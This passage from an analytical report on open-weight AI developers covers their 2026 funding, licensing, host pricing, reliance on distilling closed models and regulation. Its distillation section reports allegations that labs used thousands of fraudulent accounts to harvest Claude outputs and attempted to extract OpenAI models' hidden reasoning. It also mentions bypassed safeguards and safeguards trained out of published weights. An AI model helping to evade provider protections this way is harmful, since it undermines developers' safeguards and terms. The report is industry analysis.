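| DeepSeek | June | $7.4 billion | First outside investment |
| Moonshot | July | $3.5 billion | Private round |
| Z.ai | July | $4 billion | New shares |
| MiniMax | July | $2 billion | New shares, and bonds due in 2027 |
| Z.ai | September | $5 billion | New shares, and bonds due in September 2027 |
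| DeepSeek | October | $15 billion | Private round |

*Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that the June round valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion. The company had taken no outside money before then. The October figure comes from Bloomberg's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic, OpenAI and other US AI labs*, which says DeepSeek first sought half as much and raised its target at least twice during the talks. Its biggest investors included the battery maker CATL and a rival developer, Tencent. DeepSeek has begun to spend more on data centres.

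Moonshot was seeking $1 billion to $2 billion in July and raised $3.5 billion. It has since closed another private round at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current sales, rose from $300 million in June to $1 billion in October, and people close to the company expected it to reach $2 billion by December.

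American rivals still have far more money. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised over $100 billion, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

State support is the hardest part of developers' funding to measure. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, was among the investors who put more than $2 billion into Moonshot in May, but its investment may have been commercial. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks it is probably impossible to work out how much Chinese developers rely on subsidies. If the state would fund them when private investors left, they are financially safer than their accounts suggest, but the government would then have more say over what they publish.

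At the rates they were losing money in the first half of 2026, Z.ai's cash on 30 June and the proceeds of its July share sale would last about eight years, and MiniMax's cash and July fundraising would last nearly six. Both companies plan to expand, so these estimates are too optimistic. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled in a year, and if it keeps growing at that rate, the company's money would run out around the middle of 2028.

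### Lambert's bet

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, "as soon as later this year". He expected this to affect their models' capabilities three to nine months later. Lambert reasoned that only real revenue attracts continued investment, and that this economic constraint had not yet affected open models.

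By early December 2026 the first part of the bet looks wrong, at least for the largest companies, because DeepSeek and Moonshot both raised more money than they had set out to. The 93-day lag on 3 December shows no obvious damage to capability, but the bet did not predict any by then. Trouble starting in December 2026 would show up between March and September 2027.

Failed funding rounds get less news coverage than large ones, so it would be much harder to see investors turning away from China's smaller developers than backing them.

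The public markets show signs of strain. Z.ai's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on 26 June and closed at HK$740 on 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). That was still more than six times the price at which they began trading in January, but the fall made raising new money much more expensive. Z.ai sold shares at HK$1,588 in July and at HK$714 in September. At the July price, the September shares would have raised about $4.4 billion instead of $2 billion.

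Open-weight developers also put financial pressure on each other. Bloomberg reports that shares of Z.ai and MiniMax fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Investors speak of a "DeepSeek death zone", in which rivals that can't beat DeepSeek on either performance or price will struggle to survive. A developer with $15 billion in new money can keep prices low for a long time, so competition from another open-weight developer may be what causes the first one to run short of money.

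The best argument against the bet is that matching a result costs less than finding it. A leading company has to test many ideas to learn which ones work at scale. Even without distillation, a follower can read the papers, study the finished model, or simply learn that something is possible, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar of final runs, while MiniMax spent about $3.40. If that difference came from following, MiniMax could develop a model with an equally expensive final run for less than half of what OpenAI would spend.

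But Z.ai is a follower too, and it spent $7.10, much closer to OpenAI's figure. Without the Hailuo video models, MiniMax's final-run share also drops to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems reasonable with only three companies. The advantage probably exists, since open-weight models have stayed within months of closed ones on a small fraction of the compute, but spending ratios don't yet show how large it is.

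Lambert (2026) had already made a related argument against the bet in *How open model ecosystems compound*. Lambert pointed out that R&D takes most of the compute behind a leading model and that all the leading Chinese developers publish their work. Each can use what the others have learned, which might let them keep going longer than outsiders expect. If several of them stopped publishing, the rest would have to pay for more of their own experiments.

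Developers' funding faces harder tests in 2027. Moonshot hopes to raise up to $5 billion by listing in Hong Kong in the first quarter, though Bloomberg notes that a Chinese data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek could affect the timing or the price. MiniMax's bonds fall due during the year, as do the $3 billion of bonds that Z.ai sold in September. Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* reports that holders can exchange the Z.ai bonds for shares at HK$892.50 each. If the shares are worth less than that in September 2027, the holders will want cash instead, and Z.ai will have to repay them with money it had meant to spend largely on its next models. On Lambert's timing, the effects of a funding shortfall then would start to show in the models between December 2027 and June 2028.

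## Why do companies publish weights, and what makes them stop?

Companies publish weights when doing so helps them sell something else or reach customers and investors they could not otherwise reach. They stop, or attach conditions, when they expect to earn more as the only seller of the model. At Amazon's 2025 cloud conference, Matt Garman, who runs the company's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to RedMonk. But a year later, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model.

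### What publishers get in return

Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more people run models, no matter who made them. It publishes its own Nemotron models and defends other companies' right to publish. In late July 2026, after White House officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter opposing restrictions on open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it.

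IBM sells consulting and software, and clients that build on its Granite models have more reason to stay with IBM. Alibaba's and Google's models help bring customers to their cloud businesses. Meta can pay for its models out of advertising profits.

Developers with no such business publish to get noticed. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to the blog Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects). Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its models were good and cheap. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot passed $100 million in early March, a month after releasing K2.5. Some corporate customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars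 in advance to secure computing capacity.

Better models probably explain much of that growth. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, demand was so high that the company paused new sign-ups, even though nobody could download the weights until 27 July. Some customers may have come because Moonshot had promised the weights, but they were paying for a hosted service.

Publishing weights also brings a company free research. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that when Llama was the best open-weight model, researchers in the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and what they learned fed into later models. They now use Alibaba's Qwen by default. Lambert adds that many companies install an open model once and never replace it, so an early lead in adoption can last.

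A company that publishes weights can also take business from a competitor without earning much itself. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google's models handled nearly 40% of the gateway's tokens and DeepSeek's handled less than 1%. By July, DeepSeek's share of tokens had risen to a quarter and Google's had fallen to 11%. Google's share of spending fell too, but almost none of that money went to DeepSeek, whose V4 Flash model costs about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token.

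A cheap closed model could have undercut Google too. Publishing the weights makes the low price harder to reverse, because other hosts could keep selling V4 Flash cheaply even if DeepSeek raised its own price or closed. But the tactic has so far worked only at the cheap end of the market. Anthropic took 65% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens, and the gap between its prices and everyone else's widened.

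Chinese developers also have a government that favours open weights. RedMonk calls open weights part of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and says an $8 billion state investment fund has helped subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The fund is small next to the roughly $30 billion that four Chinese developers raised between July and October, and RedMonk doesn't suggest that companies must publish weights to receive money from it. The government's position could also change. Hindustan Times reported in July that Beijing was looking at ways to control foreigners' access to Chinese models, possibly by limiting downloads.

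### How other hosts push the price down

A developer that keeps its weights private decides who may sell its model. If it publishes them, it has to compete with other sellers of the same model as well as with rival models. Any cloud provider can download the weights for free and has to recover only the cost of running them, while the developer also has to recover the cost of research and training. Providers can therefore charge less and still make a profit, and as they undercut one another, the price falls towards the cost of computing. The developer can match that price and earn nothing towards its next model, or keep its own price and lose the customers who care most about cost.

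In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18, or 36% less. Some of that difference may come from better engineering or from the host selling at a loss to win customers.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found a similar gap for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. About 1.5 million real requests cost 4,577 yuan when a routing service chose among hosts, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at Alibaba's official prices. The comparison covers only prices and leaves out the cost of failed requests and any difference in the quality of the hosts' answers.

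Competition among hosts has increased since. According to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, written with OpenRouter's head of insights, the number of endpoints (pairings of a model and a host) handling traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342 by the autumn. The average price of a million tokens on the service, for open and closed models together, fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, partly because customers moved to cheaper models.

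Developers can still charge for running a model well. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro called Highspeed that produces answers two to three times faster at twice the price, according to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But hosts can also compete on speed, and several specialise in it.

Moonshot also seeks payment from companies that host its models. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters story from August 2026, reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three cloud companies would earn from K3. The talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with smaller platforms.

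Such a fee raises the lowest price a host can afford. If running the model costs a host *c* per million tokens and it must hand over a share *r* of its revenue, it breaks even at

price = *c* ÷ (1 − *r*)

With a 30% fee, a host has to charge 43% more than its computing costs to break even. If DeepSeek attached the same fee to V4 Flash, the host charging $0.18 would need to charge about $0.26 to keep the same amount, and its discount on DeepSeek's price would shrink from 36% to 8%. DeepSeek would collect nearly 8 cents on every million tokens the host sold, instead of nothing. Such a fee may explain why most hosts matched Moonshot's price on the day the K3 weights came out.

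The fee is valuable to Moonshot because K3 is so large. Analysts told Reuters that few customers would run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, so most business use has to go through a host. Companies that run it for their own purposes owe Moonshot nothing. If Moonshot put the same terms on a model that fits on one graphics chip, many customers would avoid the fee by running it themselves.

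Charging hosts also carries a legal risk. Interconnected points out that a contract with Moonshot gives the US government a transaction to block, but it is unclear whether courts would let the government stop a company from downloading weights.

### Who earns the money

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter. According to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, closed models handled close to 80% of tokens and took nearly 96% of revenue between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models.

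OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied, and their data leave out subscription chatbots. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try open models, because the service exists to make switching easy. Closed companies' share of the whole market was therefore probably even higher.

Open-weight models have gained a lot since then. The September figures for Vercel's gateway come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

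| Service and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of all other tokens relative to open-weight ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% | 6 times |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% | 8 times |
| OpenRouter, autumn 2026 | about 60% | 26% | 4 times |

On OpenRouter, the open-weight share of spending rose more than sixfold in about a year, but much of that money does not reach the developers. Chinese-built models account for about two thirds of the open-weight tokens there, and US-headquartered hosts serve 44% of the tokens on those models. The developer earns nothing from the tokens these hosts serve unless the licence requires a payment. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures don't show who was paid either.

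Nobody has a good figure for what the hosts earn. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) relies mainly on three startups that host open models (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI), because the large cloud companies don't seem to break out their figures by type of model. Lambert calls all the available measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

People disagree about why customers pay so much more for closed models. Nagle and Yue found that many customers chose closed models that cost more and scored worse on benchmarks than an open alternative. They suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models might explain this, but they can't separate these explanations with their data. Some firms do switch, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its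 traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

Vercel's explanation is that closed models are better at difficult work. Changing models on its gateway takes one line of code, and in July three quarters of its larger customers changed at least a tenth of their model mix, yet Anthropic still took most of the money. Vercel has a commercial interest in describing switching as easy, and a company that changes models may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. But its explanation fits the private benchmarks, on which open-weight models trail by longer than public scores suggest, so some of the choices that look wasteful in Nagle and Yue's data were probably sensible. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found almost no relationship between a model's price and its usage, and concluded that closed models keep the high-value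 tasks.

Open-weight developers began to earn substantial revenue only when their models could do some of that work. Between April and June 2026, their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway nearly tripled, while their share of spending stayed below 4%. In July, their share of spending more than doubled. Over 90% of the increase came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed, although its models were handling a quarter of the tokens by then.

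Nagle and Yue estimate that customers would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were cheaper and scored better. Open-weight developers would have gained users, but at prices close to the cost of computing.

### How four companies changed their terms

A developer with few customers loses little when other companies sell its model. As it gains customers, it has more to lose, which gives it a reason to tighten its terms.

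Moonshot did so within a year (Willison, 2026). Its licence for K2, in July 2025, asked only that businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue show the name "Kimi K2" in their products. For K3, in July 2026, Moonshot added the separate agreement for companies that sell hosted access. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud provider that sells access to models exceeds it.

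For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the hosting clause and set its own price a third lower than K3's, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The changes to the licence were plainly commercial. Moonshot dealt with safety separately by removing cybersecurity data from the model's training before publishing the model.

After experimenting with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, Alibaba has moved towards publishing more, but it treats large and small models differently. With Qwen 3.8-Max, RedMonk reports, it published a 27-billion-parameter version under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It released the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that restrict commercial use, and like Moonshot it has sought a share of revenue from large users. The split looks commercial too, with Alibaba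 giving away the model customers could run themselves and trying to charge for the one that needs a data centre.

Meta's reversal has the clearest safety explanation. Llama had been the most popular base for governments building their own language models, and Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Chile all used it. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* analyses an index of such projects in which Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 base models. In spring 2026 Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its existing form. In internal tests before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold.

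On 15 October Meta published the weights after all. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that can run on two high-end Apple desktops. Meta gave it extra safety training and reports that it met the company's thresholds for release. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the published model is version 1.2, the newest Muse Spark listed on Meta's site that day. That counts against the idea that Meta was only waiting for the model to lose its commercial value.

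The safety explanation is plausible, since Meta named a specific danger, worked on it and then published. But people can train safeguards out of published weights, and Meta doesn't mention in its announcement whether its safeguards would survive that. The licence also has a commercial purpose. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model, the same threshold Moonshot uses. DeepSeek still uses permissive licences that let anyone sell access without paying.

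Meta has also published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* dates to August.

After briefly withholding GPT-2 on safety grounds, OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. RedMonk thinks companies in this period also wanted the scarcity that comes with a closed model, which is plausible given how quickly models were gaining value. In 2025 OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss, a family small enough to run on local hardware, but it still sells its strongest models only as hosted services. Customers who can't send their data to OpenAI can use gpt-oss, and the company gives up little of its main business by releasing it. Lambert suggests gpt-oss may owe some of its success to unmet demand for small models that are good at using software tools.

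### Which reasons need a model near the frontier

IBM, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba would lose little if they could not publish their best models, because they mostly choose not to. Small models are enough for IBM's purposes. Its Granite models have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and clients run many of them on their own machines for particular tasks. Google makes its open-weight Gemma models by distillation from its closed Gemini models, so it can keep improving Gemma without publishing Gemini. OpenAI can do the same with gpt-oss, and Alibaba with its 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

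Nvidia would lose more if nobody could publish large models. Small models also create demand for chips, but running a model of K3's size takes far more hardware than running one that fits on a single chip. Closed developers would still buy Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia would depend more heavily on a few very large customers.

Moonshot and other developers without a separate business depend most on being near the frontier. Lambert describes competition among open-weight models as brutal, with only the most successful getting any use, and writes in Interconnects that Chinese developers need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win users. Their revenue depends on keeping up as well, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 earned far more per token than cheaper models by taking on work that customers had previously given to closed models. Earning hosting fees also requires large models.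 DeepSeek could undercut Google with a small, cheap model, but it would need a much stronger one to undercut Anthropic.

A developer that drops out of that competition can still find customers. Several companies building AI agents have told Lambert that they want small, fast models for narrow, repetitive tasks, and few developers make them. Lambert expects many small and mid-sized developers to turn to niches like this, or to a different business plan, in the next few years. That would keep new open-weight models coming, but most would do little to narrow the gap with the best closed ones.

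## How much do open-weight developers depend on access to closed models?

Open-weight developers keep up with far less compute, partly by learning from closed models. Observers disagree about how far these developers would fall behind without that help. The question became more practical in June 2026, when Anthropic took two of its best models offline after a government order.

### What a follower gets from a closed release

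Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of an online textbook on post-training, explains that the word also has an older, narrower meaning. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and in the older method a weaker model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of a stronger one (the teacher). If the teacher gives token *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), training reduces

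loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* points out that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal enough for this. A rival can only collect finished answers and train the student to reproduce them, which reduces −log *q*(*w*) for each token the teacher picked. Averaged over enough answers, this is equivalent to the formula above, so the student can still learn from the teacher but needs more text.

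Closed models' answers are most useful just after pre-training, when developers show a model worked examples of the tasks they want it to do. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts a typical set at around a million prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so those answers are of little direct use.

Worked examples still reduce the compute needed to start reinforcement learning, because a developer can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and would solve it in 20% after training on a rival's answers. It would need an average of 100 attempts per success without the answers and 5 with them. A developer without the answers can still have the model try many times and train it on its successes, but the first successes take 20 times as much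 compute. DeepSeek has shown that a model can learn to reason without a teacher. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, though the result was less efficient and a little erratic.

A developer can also use a closed model to grade the answers of a model it is training. The developer writes a checklist for a good answer, has the closed model score each attempt against it, and uses the score as the reward. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Lambert doubts that this helps much, because such grades are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to consult throughout training.

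Developers can benefit from a closed model without using it. Once one company shows that an approach works, others know it is worth the effort, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, with a model that scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

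### What the closed developers allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. The token estimates below use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
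|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, and replies on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use |

Even the largest of these totals is small next to the 30 trillion tokens of text used to train GLM-5.3-Flash, but it is large for worked examples. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of them. MiniMax would have had 6 to 16 times that much, although developers often use many tokens to clean up data they already have and keep only a little of the output.

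Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and details attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's collection while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model during the collection, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. If that is right, MiniMax saw value in training on the newest model's outputs.

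Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic published its totals and conclusions without the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter and used the same announcement to argue for keeping export controls on chips. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation, and Beijing had already called such complaints groundless. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "too early"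 to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

The best outside evidence is that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found in a published statistical analysis that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026). Lambert explains that this happens when developers train a model on text that another model wrote. Claude's outputs were therefore probably somewhere in K3's training data. This doesn't establish which version of Claude wrote them, or whether Moonshot collected them itself, since the internet now contains so much AI-written text.

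Fable 5 is an unlikely source for K3. It was one of Anthropic's newest models when it went offline on 12 June, about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Lambert also thinks the timing rules out much influence from Fable 5 on K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

In September Anthropic reported almost 300,000 more requests over ten days that it linked to Moonshot. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of what *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) calls "wide-scale distillation". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives much smaller numbers than that phrase suggests. OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts, not necessarily successful, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. They came from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI didn't specify how many had links to Moonshot. The attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July,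 after K3 had launched, so most of them can't have contributed to it. They could have contributed to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but Lambert considers even the DeepSeek total, about ten times larger, too small to matter.

### How much of the catching up comes from distillation

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no estimate.

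Epoch AI made a rough estimate in April 2026 and concluded that distillation probably couldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it might have the same effect as multiplying a developer's compute several times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another is OpenAI's mini models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially ones that need a lot of factual knowledge.

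A model's size limits how much it can learn through distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into several smaller Qwen models. The scores below are for AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
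| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

It is possible to turn Epoch AI's estimate into months. Compute in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. If closed developers' methods also become 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Moonshot says its own did between K2 and K3, their effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year. A follower that loses an advantage worth a factor of *k* then falls back by

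months lost = 12 × log *k* ÷ log 12.5

Losing the ability to distill closed models would set a developer back about three months if distillation doubles its effective compute, five if it triples it, and eight and a half if it increases it sixfold, which is Epoch AI's upper limit. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so even a three-month loss would be serious.

The calculation probably overstates the loss, because it assumes a developer without closed models would find nothing to replace them. The Zyphra essay argues that American companies already pay human experts to write worked examples, and that Chinese developers use models instead mainly because they are cheaper. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Developers can also learn from open-weight models. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning Inkling, according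 to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Lambert says open research teams have had trouble using the newest models as teachers.

Epoch AI's examples also date mostly from 2025. Lambert argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance, and doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese developers achieve in post-training. Lambert expects it to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as the physics tested by the CritPt benchmark, on which American companies are far ahead.

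Many of the people making these arguments have a stake in them. Lambert builds open models, Zyphra's developers distil from other models, and Anthropic sells the product it says rivals are copying. But the technical argument about reinforcement learning is strong, and it fits Z.ai's reliance on post-training and experiments. Losing access to closed models would probably delay a developer with that kind of operation by three months or less. A newer developer could be delayed longer, because it would also have to build the training tasks and the software for running them.

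### When the closed models are restricted too

Closed developers already limit what rivals can learn from their models. OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Lambert says answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts and is working on ways to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation. These companies still sell access to their models, and in February 2026 Lambert thought no leading company would soon risk withdrawing API access, because selling that access is too basic a part of the business.

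Four months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department relied on export controls meant to protect national security. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government has not published the order, and Anthropic says the concern was about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Distillation doesn't seem to have been the reason.

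Anthropic later chose to hold models back. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier and stayed on sale. A rival who wants Claude's answers therefore loses nothing until Anthropic has a much better model that outsiders can't use.

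Mythos is a partial test of what happens then. Anthropic held it back from February to June, and Amodei has said the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. Yet by the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, rivalled Mythos at hacking. Z.ai wasn't among the three companies accused in February. Its model caught up, or nearly did, with little time to learn from Mythos, though it may have had help from other closed models, since GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in hacking ability in April. Epoch AI's tests also put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so Anthropic may have overstated its ability.

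If closed developers stopped releasing better models, open-weight models could slow down and appear to catch up at the same time. Suppose closed models gain two points a month on some test and the best open-weight model is ten points behind. Closed developers then stop releasing new models at 70 points but keep improving them in private. Open-weight models either keep gaining two points a month or, without newer closed models to learn from, slow to one and a half.

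| | At the freeze | Four months later, same speed | Four months later, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight score | 60 | 68 | 66 |
| Gap to the best public closed model | 10 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| Lag behind public closed models | 5 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| Gap to the best unreleased model | 10 points | 10 points | 12 points |

The gap in points shrinks in both cases, even though the open-weight models are no closer to the best unreleased model. The lag in months is a better measure until an open-weight model passes 70 points. The lag then falls to zero because no public closed model scores higher, so it is no longer informative.

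A complete freeze is still a long way off. Anthropic's pause binds only Anthropic, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As long as one of them keeps selling its best model, open-weight developers have a teacher model that is at most slightly worse than any being withheld. They would notice a difference only if most of the leading companies held back for more than a few months.

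Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even that would be a temporary setback. It argues that independent laboratories would suffer most, while large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's video. This is more reassuring for Chinese AI in general than for open weights, because the independents include Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Alibaba could absorb the loss more easily, but it has been more hesitant to release the weights of its largest models.

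The number of releases would probably change little, since developers can make small models by distilling their own larger ones. A long freeze would do more harm to the flow of ideas. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and deploys it widely, and rivals work out what changed and copy it. If a company used its advance only internally, rivals would have no product to examine and might not know the advance existed. They could still discover it themselves, but Epoch AI notes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute for experiments.

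## Which government rules restrict publishing frontier weights?

No American, Chinese or European law yet bars a company from publishing weights simply because its model is too capable. Some laws add paperwork or safety duties, and several American proposals would limit who may host or use weights that are already public. China's draft export controls of October 2026 come closest to a capability limit, although the commerce ministry has promised to approve open releases automatically.

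| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | What it affects | A ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing before release | Voluntary; left out open-weight models in August 2026 | Companies that opt in | Closed models only | No |
| US sanctions, blacklisting or a hosting ban | Considered in July 2026, then shelved | Chinese developers and their American partners | Hosting and use | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publication, through disclosure | No |
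| EU AI Act | In force | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Publication, through extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Chinese export registration | In force since 16 October 2026 | Chinese technology exporters | Publication and licensing abroad | No |
| Chinese export licences | Draft | Chinese technology exporters | Publication and deployment abroad | Potentially |

### Why American export controls miss published weights

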